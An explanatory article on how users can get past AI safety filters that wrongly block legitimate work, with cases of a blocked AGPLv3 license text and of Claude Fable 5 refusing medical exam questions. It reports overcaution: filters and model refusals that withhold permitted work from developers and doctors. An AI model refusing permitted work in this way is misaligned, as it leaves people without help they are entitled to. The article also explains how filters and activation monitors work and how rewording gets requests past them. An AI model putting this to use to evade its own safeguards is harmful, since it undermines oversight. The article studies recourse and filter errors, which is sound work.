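# User recourse when AI safety filters block legitimate work

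## Safety filters, wrongful blocks and the meaning of recourse

A safety filter is a program, separate from the main AI model, that checks requests or answers and can stop them. It is a classifier, meaning that it sorts its inputs into categories such as "acceptable" and "dangerous". AI companies place these filters around chatbots, coding assistants and the interfaces through which other businesses use their models, mainly to keep a small number of people from getting help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious harms. Filters sometimes treat a legitimate request or answer as dangerous, which is called a false positive. The person affected may be a biologist, a security engineer or someone with no connection to any dangerous field.

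A wrongly blocked user's options depend on where the filter sits and what it takes as input. Since about 2017, computer scientists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in lending and hiring, where automated systems reject applicants. They call the subject algorithmic recourse. Recourse is a person's ability to change an automated decision through actions open to them. The early papers focused on loan applicants, but their definitions also apply to safety filters with a few adjustments.

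### Where filters sit

A filter can check the request before the main model writes anything. Google's Gemini documentation, *Safety and content filters*, lists the codes a developer receives when a request is blocked at this stage: one for prohibited content, one for "other" reasons, and one for a block with no specified reason. Separate filters check the answer while the model is producing it. When one of these blocks an answer, it empties the field that would have held the answer and sends no feedback to the model, so the model can't reliably explain why the answer disappeared.

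An answer can also stop halfway. Since Claude 4, Anthropic has run classifiers on its Claude models' answers as they are being generated, according to its *Handle streaming refusals*. Its developer guide *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial text that has arrived. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a more elaborate system, according to a summary by the security vendor NeuralTrust. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on cybersecurity or biology, and a second model then decides whether the response breaks the rules. In some versions, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating text. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, OpenAI's system pauses the answer until another check has decided whether to resume.

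Many filters check more than the latest message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for users of the company's high-end Fable models, says that the checks extend to stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. A person can therefore trigger a filter with text they did not write and may never have read. Earlier messages count too, so the most natural response to a block, sending the same request again, triggers the filter again if the offending passage is still in the conversation.

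The last place is the account. OpenAI tells users of GPT-5.6 that additional safety checks on cybersecurity and biology can depend on recent account activity as well as the request itself. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, describes a system that sent a single suspicious request to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber abilities. After repeated flags, the system could send all of the account's requests there until the user got the restriction lifted through an identity program or it expired.

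### Block, fallback and refusal

Filters often use numerical scores to decide what to block. Google's configurable filters cover four categories of harm: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. In each category, the filter gives content two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that it is harmful and one for its severity, and sorts the scores into levels from negligible to high. The application's developer sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any content that reaches it.

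Google illustrates this with a harmless case. Its sample code asks the model for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, and tells it to be as mean as possible. The sample answer gets a harassment probability of 0.72, which counts as medium. The code sets the blocking threshold at "low and above", so the user receives nothing. The same text would have gone through at the setting that blocks only high scores.

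A safety filter can block a flagged request, which leaves the user with no answer, or fall back by handing it to a less capable model. Fable uses both. As of late 2026, its filters send flagged biology requests to the weaker Claude Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8, but they block attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, though a user can turn this off, edit the message and try Fable again. Businesses that build on Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves. If they have not, a request that a weaker model would have answered in Anthropic's app gets an empty response in their product, and the end user cannot change that setting through a prompt.

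A refusal, unlike a filter block, is the main model's own decision to decline. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) make this distinction explicitly in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, although Anthropic's interface labels both events "refusal". Another field can name the kind of filter responsible, but it is sometimes empty. The shared label is unfortunate because the two events call for different responses. Explaining the context may change the model's decision, but a filter treats the explanation as more text to score, which may raise or lower the score.

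### Why most blocked users can be innocent

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests in a day, 100 of them malicious, and has a rather good filter that catches all 100 and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest. The filter then stops about 5,000 legitimate requests along with the 100 malicious ones, so about 50 of every 51 requests it stops are legitimate.

These figures are invented, but the result does not depend much on the details. Let m be the share of requests that are malicious, d the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and e the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. Then

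share of stopped requests that are legitimate = (1 − m)e / [(1 − m)e + md].

When m is tiny, the first term dominates unless e is also tiny. Even if the error rate were cut tenfold, to 0.05%, five of every six requests the filter blocks would still be legitimate. For wrongful blocks to only equal correct ones, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 legitimate requests.

An error rate of 0.5% can also affect a heavy user often. If errors fell at random, someone whose coding assistant sends 200 requests a day would have about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful flag each day. In practice, errors are concentrated in certain subjects. Anthropic acknowledges that benign security work, beneficial life-science work and ordinary machine-learning work can all set off the filters for those subjects. If 20,000 of the million requests concerned such subjects and drew 4,000 of the 5,000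 false positives, the people making them would have one request in five wrongly blocked. Everyone else would have about one in a thousand blocked, and might not understand why others complain.

The filter may still be well tuned. A company may accept 50 wrongful stops to prevent one request that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Bricken and colleagues wrote at Fable 5's launch that its filters were "tuned first for robustness", with a known increase in false positives. But a flag alone is weak evidence about the person. In the example, it leaves a 2% chance that the request was malicious, which is little basis for measures against a whole account unless the flags accumulate in a pattern that ordinary professional work would not produce.

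### Recourse in lending and hiring

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a way to explain automated decisions without describing the system's inner workings. A counterfactual explanation states how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to differ. For example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Such explanations are meant to help a person understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time.

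A counterfactual explanation can be true but useless to the person who receives it, such as "You would have received the loan if you were ten years younger." *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) therefore considers only changes a person can make. It defines recourse as the ability to change a model's decision by altering "actionable" inputs, such as income, as opposed to age or marital status. Some inputs can change in only one direction, such as whether a person has a doctorate. For a rejected applicant, the paper's method searches the permitted changes for the easiest one that reverses the decision, and it can also prove that no such change exists. The paper suggests sending applicants a list of the changes that would work, called a flipset. One item in its made-up example is to go from five credit cards to three.

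Definitions have multiplied since then. A survey by Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) collected several overlapping ones, along with the older legal sense of action to remedy a legal difficulty. Ustun and colleagues' narrower definition is the one that matters for filters, because it covers what the person can change while the decision system stays the same.

### When no action helps

The most useful tools for studying filters come from Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, who asked how one could prove that a person has no recourse. Write x for the list of features on which the decision depends, and f(x) for the decision, with 1 for "allow" and 0 for "deny". The action set A(x) contains the changes that a person in situation x can realistically make, including the option of changing nothing. The reachable set contains every situation the person can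 get to by using the action set:

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}.

A person in situation x has no recourse exactly when

f(x′) = 0 for every x′ in R(x).

In words, the decision is "deny" at every point the person can reach. Kothari and colleagues call this a fixed prediction.

Their small example has two features, whether a loan applicant has applied before and whether the applicant is at least 60. Both can change from "no" to "yes", but neither can change back. In their invented data, the most accurate possible model rejects only the 42 applicants with "yes" on both, 15 of whom would have repaid the loan. Those 15 cannot get approved because they cannot change either answer. The model is as accurate as those two features permit, so the problem is the choice of features. Fixed predictions can also cover whole groups. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via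 Confined Regions*, cite a model for allocating donated livers in the United Kingdom that ruled out all young patients, however ill they were.

One successful attempt proves that recourse exists, but proving that it does not exist requires checking every reachable point. A method that has checked only some of them and found no success must abstain. Similarly, a user who has tried five rewordings without success cannot tell whether recourse exists. The company can run its own filter as often as it likes, so it is far better placed to give a definite answer.

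The theory needs some care when applied to filters, because a loan applicant changes their finances, while a user mostly changes text, which is quick and easy. Other features belong to the person, such as whether the company has verified their account, and not everyone is equally able to change these. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) made this point about lending in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, noting that opening a savings account looks easy to a programmer but may be impossible for an undocumented immigrant. They wanted panels of affected people and experts to have a say in what counts as actionable.

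A fixed prediction is a defect in lending, but Kothari and colleagues argue that content moderation models *should* assign fixed predictions, because malicious users could otherwise evade detection by altering superficial features. A poisoner could use the same rewording that gets an honest chemist past a filter. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish recourse from manipulation by whether the altered features are relevant to the decision, and they point out that "relevant" can mean either what the system responds to or what it ought to respond to. An alarming word in a harmless request is relevant only in the first sense, so removing it looks like manipulation to someone who trusts the filter and like a fair correction to someone who does not.

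### Changes that alter the request

Recourse must also preserve the user's goal, because a user can nearly always get some answer by asking for something else. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), a study of the explanations that language models write for denied requests, separates out the goal features, which are the parts of a request that define what the person is asking for. If a student is applying for a particular grant, advice to apply for a different one does not count as recourse. Nor does advice to read a document without editing it, if an employee wants permission to edit it.

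If the decision is "deny" for every combination of the other features when the goal features, G, keep their values from the original request, then G alone forces the denial. No explanation, however accurate, can then give the person recourse, because any change that would reverse the denial would also turn the request into a different one. The test is demanding because it lets all the other features vary, including some that the person could never change in practice. If none of these changes reverses the denial, a smaller action set cannot help either.

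### A worked example

A warehouse safety officer wants a list of cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed, so that staff can shelve them apart. Four yes/no features describe the request: whether the wording is sensitive, whether it states a purpose, whether the account is verified, and whether a correct answer must contain sensitive content. The officer's first request mentions toxic gas, states no purpose and comes from an unverified account. A correct answer must name the dangerous combinations.

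The officer can reword the request and truthfully state its purpose. Assume for now that the officer can also join a verification program, in which a company checks who a user is and then relaxes some filters for that user. The fourth feature is a goal feature, which leaves three features to change and eight reachable points. A list that leaves out combinations of these changes is of no use to the warehouse.

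Filter A adds one point for sensitive wording and two if answering would require sensitive content. It subtracts one point for a stated purpose and one for a verified account, and it blocks at a score of two or more. Filter B checks the finished answer and blocks it if it contains sensitive content.

| Sensitive wording | Stated purpose | Verified account | Sensitive content required | Score under A | Filter A | Filter B |
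|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | yes | 3 | block | block |
| no | no | no | yes | 2 | block | block |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 2 | block | block |
| no | yes | no | yes | 1 | allow | block |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 2 | block | block |
| no | no | yes | yes | 1 | allow | block |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | allow | block |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0 | allow | block |

The top row is the original request. Under filter A the officer has recourse, since four of the eight points lead to an answer, but no single change is enough. An officer who first rewords the request, then restores the old wording and adds the purpose, will be blocked both times and might well give up one step short of the combination that works.

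If the company offers no verification program, an officer can reach only the first four rows, and one of them succeeds. If the company then tightens filter A to block at a score of 1, only the bottom row succeeds, and an officer who cannot verify the account has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues described the same effect in credit scoring, where an applicant may have recourse at one threshold but none at a stricter one.

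Filter B blocks all eight points, so its decision is fixed. Wording, honesty and identity have no effect because the filter checks only the answer, and the list of combinations that makes the answer correct also makes it look dangerous. An audit that ignored the officer's goal would miss that the decision is fixed, because it would include eight more points where the answer needs no sensitive content, and filter B allows all of those. At those points, the officer could get general advice on reading product labels, but not the list of combinations.

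When the filter triggers a fallback instead of a block, the same method applies once "allow" is defined. A fallback may already meet the officer's need if any competent answer will do. But if the work requires the stronger model, the officer has to count a fallback as a denial and search the reachable set again.

### Recourse, contestation and correcting the filter

Recourse in this sense does not change the system's decision rule, f. The person instead changes the input x to one for which f already gives the desired result. A user whose request was wrongly blocked may feel that the system should change instead, since there was nothing wrong with x.

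Venkatasubramanian and Alfano accommodate that complaint by distinguishing two kinds of unfavorable decision. In the first, a loan applicant has defaulted on several loans and needs to improve their finances. In the second, the applicant repaid on time, but the lender's records show a default. The second applicant should not have to change anything and needs a way to get the record corrected, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call appeal. Their proposed notice covers both cases by listing the changes that would produce a favorable result and an authority to contact if the applicant already meets those conditions.

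When a filter makes the corresponding error, it usually has the request exactly as the user wrote it but misinterprets it, so there is no wrong database entry to correct. In an appeal, the user therefore asks the company to review a particular block, ban or rejected application and reach a different decision on the same input. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, use a wider term, contestability, for the ability to challenge automated decisions. They argue that an explanation is not enough, and that people also need a way to dispute the decision and a process for reviewing it. European data-protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions.

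A company can also change the filter itself, which alters the result for everyone who makes similar requests. Anthropic invites users to report wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button and says the reports help it narrow the filters, but its help page includes no promise that anyone will review the sender's own case or release the missing answer. Developers whose requests trip the filter against extracting the model's reasoning have something closer to an appeal. If a reworded request still fails, Anthropic tells them to contact support and include the request's identification number.

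An update to a filter can unblock a request without any action by the user. Anthropic updated its biology classifier for Fable on August 6, 2026, so a request that failed in July may have succeeded later in August. A change in requirements can also defeat a person's efforts to meet them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who retakes courses for a year to reach the grade average that a department requires, then reapplies and finds that the department has raised the requirement.

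## License text that Claude's output filter blocked

Most open-source projects include a file with the full text of a license, which tells others what they may do with the code. In *Tell HN*, a May 2026 post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the developer freedomben described asking Claude to add such a file to three projects. The license was the AGPLv3, which requires anyone who runs a modified version of the software as an online service to offer the source code to that service's users. The most recent attempt ended with the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy", and freedomben had reproduced the failure four times in all.

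A copyright filter blocked the text, and nobody involved thought the AGPLv3 was dangerous. The case is still useful for understanding safety filters because they can also block the only answer that would help the user, however the user words the request. The problem is easy to see here because nobody disputes that the license text is harmless, and anyone can look up the correct answer.

### Reports since 2025

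Other developers had already hit the same error. In September 2025, mccoyb described in *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license* an attempt to add the GPLv3, a close relative of the AGPLv3, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The agent first tried to download the text from gnu.org, the license's official home, but got a "too many requests" response. It then started to write out the text itself, and the filter stopped it. When mccoyb pasted the whole license into the prompt, Claude Code created the file.

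A few months later, Chris Drake, in *How to turn this off?* (2026), complained of frequent blocks on several unrelated projects in Cursor, a code editor that runs models from several companies. Drake gave a license file as an example and noticed that the blocks came when the model was writing out text it would have made more sense to copy. Cursor's staff replied that the filtering happened at Anthropic and that no setting in Cursor could turn it off. They also knew of no other users who had hit it unexpectedly, although mccoyb's report had been public for months.

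It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the problem for licenses. Anthropic's error reference for Claude Code still listed the message on November 28, 2026, which shows that the filter still exists, but it may no longer block the AGPLv3. *Error*, a Japanese troubleshooting post from September (claudehowto, 2026), covers two reports of the same error on Claude Code's public issue tracker. One user had asked for lorem ipsum, the filler text that designers use to test page layouts, and the other had been editing a text file. Both reports were marked as resolved, but claudehowto found no fix in them that a user could apply.

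### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* states that these blocks "do not reflect Anthropic's judgments about the propriety of any content". They generally result from the company's efforts to stop people from using Claude to reproduce existing material. Anthropic acknowledges that some users trigger the filter without intending to copy anything.

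The explanation does not mention licenses, but it fits them well. The AGPLv3 runs to more than 5,000 words and appears in identical form in many code repositories, so a model can easily memorize it. It is an odd target for copyright protection, though, because its opening lines allow everyone to copy and distribute it verbatim. They also forbid changing it, so a version altered enough to pass the filter would be useless to the developer.

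Some users suspected a different motive. The blocks were starting to feel intentional to freedomben, and in June 2026 a Reddit user suggested that Anthropic was targeting licenses that restrict commercial use. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude AI Blocks Copyleft Software Licenses* reports that the Reddit user had been trying to add the AGPLv3 to their own project and then tested 13 licenses. gentic.news' *Anthropic Blocks Claude from Outputting GPL, Apache, 7 Other Licenses*, a machine-written summary of the test, lists eight that Claude did not reproduce, including the GPLv3, the AGPLv3 and Apache 2.0, and five that it did, including MIT and two BSD licenses.

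The test is weak evidence that the filter targets particular license terms. The five licenses that passed are all very short, so length would explain the pattern about as well. Apache 2.0 also allows commercial use and does not require people to share their modifications. The blocked lorem ipsum is further evidence against the theory, because it contains no license terms and a filter against copying could easily catch it. The message that gentic.news quotes, "I'm not able to reproduce the full license text verbatim", sounds like a refusal by the model itself, so the test may not have measured the filter.

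### Why rewording cannot produce a blocked text

The argument that the developer has no recourse rests on three premises:

1. The filter's decision depends only on the answer. Two identical answers get the same decision, whatever the prompts were.
2. Only one answer will do, namely the exact text of the license.
3. The filter blocks that text.

No prompt will get the developer the license text from Claude. The filter blocks the license whenever Claude responds with it, and any other response is no use, even if it passes the filter.

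It helps to separate three sets of answers. Let C be the answers that would complete the user's task, B the answers that the filter blocks, and M the answers that the model would write in response to some prompt open to the user. Rewording can work only if

(C ∩ M) \ B ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one answer is acceptable to the user, within the model's reach and outside the blocked region. In the license case, C contains a single text, t. If t is in B, nothing is left, however large M is. A better model or a more skillful prompt only enlarges M.

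In recourse theory terms, the exact text is a goal feature, and the block is a fixed prediction as long as the developer keeps that goal. The proof requires all three premises but no access to the filter's code or threshold. The reports give reason to doubt at least two of the premises.

### When another answer would do

The second premise depends on how one describes the task. The developer wants a project with the right license file in it, and Claude can provide that without writing the text itself. A coding agent can run a command that downloads the license from its official source and saves it to the project. The agent then writes only one short line with a web address, so a filter against copying has no license text to match.

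Claude may be unable to complete a request to "write out the AGPLv3", but the developer may well get the same file by asking it to "download the AGPLv3 and save it as LICENSE". The download can still fail for other reasons, as mccoyb found. This workaround isn't available in a chatbot with no access to the user's files, because the text has to appear in the answer.

Filling a page with lorem ipsum is a clearer example of a task with many solutions. The user in claudehowto's account wanted to see how a page would look with text on it, and almost any text would have worked. The user could have asked for a few paragraphs of invented product description, which would contain no familiar text for the filter to detect.

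Even when a request has many acceptable answers, a filter will block all of them if they share the feature it reacts to. The warehouse officer's list of dangerous product combinations could be worded in thousands of ways, and a filter that reacts to the combinations themselves would block every version. The same can happen with medical answers.

### When the filter's decision varies

The first premise rules out chance, but a filter may not give the same text the same score every time. Suppose it lets the license through on a fraction q of attempts, independently of one another. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

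1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q, the chance that an attempt passes, is 0.2, the developer has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Four recorded failures therefore do not prove that the filter would block the request every time. Even if half of all attempts passed, four in a row would fail about 6% of the time, and freedomben reported the number of failures but not the number of attempts.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically re-sends a request once if the filter stops the response before Claude has finished thinking or started on any text or action. If the filter cuts off a license partway through, Claude Code doesn't re-send the request, so the developer would have to do it by hand.

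Doing that many times could put the account at risk, because Anthropic warns that it may suspend or close the accounts of people who repeatedly try to extract copyrighted text. A developer who asks for the same license ten times, or asks for it one section at a time, is doing nothing wrong, but the account's history could look much like that of someone trying to extract a novel.

### When context or identity counts

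The most direct evidence against the first premise is that mccoyb succeeded after pasting the license into the prompt. Both attempts were for the same file, but one was blocked. Perhaps the filter, or some other part of the system, treats text the user supplies differently from text the model recalls. That would make sense for a filter against reproduction, since a model that repeats what the user just pasted reveals nothing new. But this is a single report from 2025, and chance variation could also explain it.

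If pasting does work reliably, the developer has recourse, but it is of little use because anyone who can paste the full license can save it as a file without help.

A filter could also consider whether the person is entitled to copy the material. A later dispute arose over an anti-copying rule that did not consider this. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. In late October 2026, Claude Code began to decline the work, citing an instruction against reproducing games. The model itself refused, rather than a filter blocking its output. Anthropic's support bot reportedly told the developer that the policy covered all customers without exception. The developer appealed and asked for a way to verify professionals.

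Verification would be hard in that dispute. One commenter objected that unless the work was for the rights holders, it was no different from any other reverse-engineered copy, so Anthropic would have to establish who held the rights to each game. Everyone has permission to copy the AGPLv3, so Anthropic would not need to check anyone's identity. It could exempt the standard open-source licenses by keeping a list of their texts.

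### A test for blocked answers

A blocked user can ask how many different answers would complete the task and whether any of them would pass the filter. Describing the task too narrowly can make the user miss a solution, as it does with the license file. To test the filter, the user can request an acceptable answer that differs in substance from the blocked one. The user learns little from rewording the request if it would lead to the same text.

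| What the user needs | Acceptable answers | Does any of them pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The AGPLv3 written out in a chat | One | No, if the filter consistently blocks the text |
| The AGPLv3 saved in a project | The full text, or a command that downloads it | The command probably does |
| Filler text for a page layout | Practically unlimited | Probably, if the filler is original |
| A list of dangerous product combinations | Many wordings with the same content | No, if that content is the trigger |

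The company can answer the second question by running its filter on a set of correct answers, without the model or a prompt. If the filter blocks all of them, rewording the request won't help. Anthropic advises users who get this error to rephrase their last message or take a different approach. In the license case, only a different approach is likely to help.

### Remaining ways to get the license

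The simplest solution is to take the text from its official source and save it by hand, which takes a minute or two. This gets the work done but does not count as recourse, because the filter's decision stays the same and the developer just no longer needs it to change. Asking Claude Code to download the file does count as recourse if it works, because the developer reaches the same goal through a different request that the system allows.

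Switching to another tool is not recourse either, since it replaces one decision system with another. Cursor's staff suggested trying a different model, and freedomben planned to move at least some work to OpenAI's Codex. Some tools let users turn a filter off. A blog post from Devin, a competitor of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, describes turning off Copilot's filter against duplicated code and then getting Copilot to produce GPL license text from a couple of lines of a header comment. That setting is part of a Copilot user's action set, so changing it is recourse.

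The developer can also report the error, and Anthropic welcomes feedback on these blocks. Claude Code's error reference has instructions for reporting a false positive and applying for verified access when the block concerns cybersecurity, but its entry on the content filter includes neither. Cursor's staff offered to look into Drake's case if Drake could reproduce the block with privacy mode turned off and send them the request ID. Some developers of confidential software could not turn privacy mode off.

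Users can also file reports on the public issue tracker, but it is crowded. *Claude Code's 32K Issue Tracker Tells a Story Anthropic Probably Doesn't Love* describes an analysis that counted about 2,200 new issues a week. Of the roughly 26,000 closed issues, bots had marked 37.5% as duplicates, and another 11.6% had been closed automatically for inactivity. A report in either group may still add to the evidence of a problem, but the person who filed it gets no decision on their own case.

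Anthropic could also narrow the filter to allow the AGPLv3, but that is not recourse because the blocked user cannot make it happen.

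## Medical questions that Claude Fable 5 refused

A doctor with a diagnostic question has more options than a developer who needs an exact license text, because the question can be asked and answered in many ways. In the summer of 2026, Fable 5 left a large number of medical questions unanswered. One research group reworded more than a thousand of them, but fewer than one in ten then got an answer. A change that Anthropic made to its biology filter in August seems to have helped far more with everyday medical questions, but users could not have made that change themselves.

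### A deliberately broad filter

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company announced that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Two months later, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it wrote that it had intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked".

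Filters on earlier Claude models covered a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic doubted that this was still enough, partly because well-funded attackers might want help with risky research that those filters would miss, and partly because the models had become much better at real scientific work. Its main example concerned adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Without any training for the task, Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some filters removed, beat specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. That skill could help a gene-therapy company, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

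The filter was so broad mainly because Anthropic wanted to release the model soon. Teaching a filter to tell harmless biology from dangerous biology takes repeated rounds of training and testing, and Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers. Opus 4.8 could take over the flagged requests because, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones.

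According to the launch post, under 5% of sessions on average had any fallback. That figure covers all users, so it is of little use for estimating the rate among doctors or biologists.

A small unsigned test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of how much refusals varied by subject, which the average didn't show. It put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 answered every question on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. It refused all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and answered only 4 of the 15 on virology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

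### A study that counted unanswered questions separately

The most detailed evidence comes from *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026), which compares Fable 5 with two older Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight sets of medical test questions. Four sets contain only text, and four include images such as X-rays and tissue slides. The researchers marked all answers against fixed keys and counted unanswered questions separately as refusals, whether the model or a filter was responsible.

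Fable 5 left 1,945 questions unanswered, all of them in six of the eight sets:

| Test | Questions | Unanswered by Fable 5 | Fable 5's accuracy on the rest | Opus 4.8's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 222 (17.4%) | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 305 (12.4%) | 66.1% | 52.7% |
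| MedXpertQA, images | 400 | 32 (8.0%) | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| PathVQA (tissue images) | 171 | 71 (41.5%) | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| RareBench (rare-disease diagnosis) | 1,122 | 1,115 (99.4%) | Only 6 usable answers | 27.4% |

The RareBench figure for Opus 4.8 is the share of cases in which its first diagnosis was correct. The other models each left at most 0.4% of the questions unanswered on the three text exams, and they refused no cases on RareBench.

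Counting Fable 5's refusals as wrong answers would lower its MedQA score from 96.6% to 79.7%, the lowest of the four models, and make it look as if Anthropic's newest model knew less medicine than its predecessors. But the last two columns of the table don't cover quite the same questions, because Opus 4.8's scores include the ones that Fable 5 refused. A fair comparison would score every model on only the questions that Fable 5 answered.

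Whether Fable 5 answered a MedQA question depended much more on its subject than on its difficulty. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 got wrong or left unanswered. About 92% of the unanswered questions came from Step 1, the part of the licensing exam on basic science, compared with 45% of the answered ones. Fable 5 left about 30% of Step 1 questions unanswered, compared with 3% of the more clinical ones. The split was nearly the same for the image questions from MedXpertQA, at 29% and 4%.

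### What stopped the answers

Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish the cause of the refusals. They knew about the biology filter but expected it to trigger a fallback to Opus 4.8. Instead, the interface listed Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 cases, probably because the study's requests did not enable the fallback. Developers have to set it up in every request, as Bricken and colleagues warned at launch.

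The biology filter is the most likely cause of most of the missing answers. The launch post announced a fallback for *most* biology and chemistry requests, and Bricken and colleagues listed "lab methods" and "molecular mechanisms" as the filter's subjects. Step 1 of the licensing exam has many questions about molecular mechanisms. The researchers thought the questions looked too harmless for the filter as Anthropic had described it, because they inferred its purpose from the virus-shell prediction. That has little in common with phenylketonuria, an inherited disease that hospitals routinely screen newborns for. It is less clear why the filter caught nearly every rare-disease case.

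A fuller log might have settled the matter. The study's log included each response's stop reason, text, token counts and model name, but not the field that can show which filter was responsible.

### Empty answers and interrupted answers

Whether rewording can help depends partly on whether the trigger lies in the question or in the answer.

All the unanswered RareBench cases came back with no text. Okonkwo and colleagues concluded that the filter had acted before the model wrote anything, which would mean that something in the request triggered it. That is plausible, but a filter that cut the model off during hidden reasoning could also leave an empty answer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 can reason at length before it answers, developers cannot turn this off, and the interface hides the reasoning. The researchers report using no extended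 thinking, but they had no way to prevent it on Fable 5.

The unsigned exam test is stronger evidence that the question triggered the filter. Its prompt asked for only the letter of the correct option. A single letter contains nothing harmful to block, so the trigger must have been in the question or in the model's reasoning about it.

Of the 305 unanswered questions on the specialist text exam, 266 came back empty and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning before the system blocked them. In those 39 cases, the request evidently passed any initial check, and something stopped the answer partway. The researchers also used keywords to detect refusals, so a few ordinary answers might have been counted among them. There can't be many, because the same keywords flagged at most 0.3% of the other models' responses.

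An interruption shows when the filter acted, but not whether the answer alone triggered it. If the filter evaluates the question and the growing answer together, the question might bring it close to its threshold, and a few sentences about, say, a receptor might then push it over. If every correct answer has to include the sensitive content, the user is in the same position as the developer with the license. Answers to multiple-choice questions usually don't have to include it. The study's prompt allowed the model to explain itself before giving the letter, so asking for the letter alone might have avoided some of these blocks. That would help someone checking an answer key, but not a student who wants to know why the answer is right.

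### Rewording as a test of recourse

The researchers suspected that their RareBench prompt was partly why cases had gone unanswered. In it, they had told the model that it was a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist, listed the patient's symptoms and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. They wrote a plainer version that only listed the patient's features and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, then sent it for all 1,115 unanswered cases.

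This is a good test of recourse, although it was not designed as one. The goal features, which are the symptoms and the request for ten ranked diagnoses, stayed the same except for the loss of the word "rare". The wording around them changed, and any user can change that. The plain prompt got answers in 104 cases, or 9.3%. The answers were useful, since the correct diagnosis came first in 41 of them and appeared somewhere in the list in 49.

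In those 104 cases, a user could have got an answer by rewording the prompt. The other 1,011 results prove much less, because the researchers tried only two of the possible prompts in each case. They removed context but did not try adding any, such as a truthful statement of what the diagnosis was for. Okonkwo and colleagues fairly conclude that a simpler prompt will fail about nine times in ten.

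### Could the 104 answers be luck?

The study sent each prompt once per case and never repeated the original prompt, so some cases might have gone through on a second attempt without any rewording. The study's own numbers put a rough limit on how many. Let pᵢ be the chance that case i gets past the filter with the original prompt. The expected number of cases that pass in the first run is the sum of these chances, Σpᵢ. If the researchers had repeated the same prompt for the cases that failed, the expected number of new passes would have been

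Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ.

Only seven cases got past the filter in the first run, six with usable answers and one with an answer the researchers could not read. Repeating the original prompt should therefore have gotten about seven more through, or perhaps 15 if the first run happened to let through unusually few. Chance might explain a few of the 104 answers, but not most.

The filter could also have changed between the two runs, since Anthropic can retune it on its servers without changing the model. Repeating the original prompt alongside the plain one would have ruled this out with little extra work.

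### Who could get an answer by rewording

RareBench combines cases from four sources, and the paper gives a refusal rate for each. It attributes these rates to the original prompt, which cannot be right. For one source, HMS, the rate is 48.8% of 82 cases, which would leave 42 cases that were not refused, but the original prompt left only seven in the whole benchmark. The four rates together imply 1,011 refusals among 1,115 cases, exactly the result of the plain prompt. Read that way, they show whom the rewording helped:

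| Source of the cases | Unanswered at first | Answered after rewording | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| MME | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 54 | 15% |
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 2 | 0.3% |
| All | 1,115 | 104 | 9.3% |

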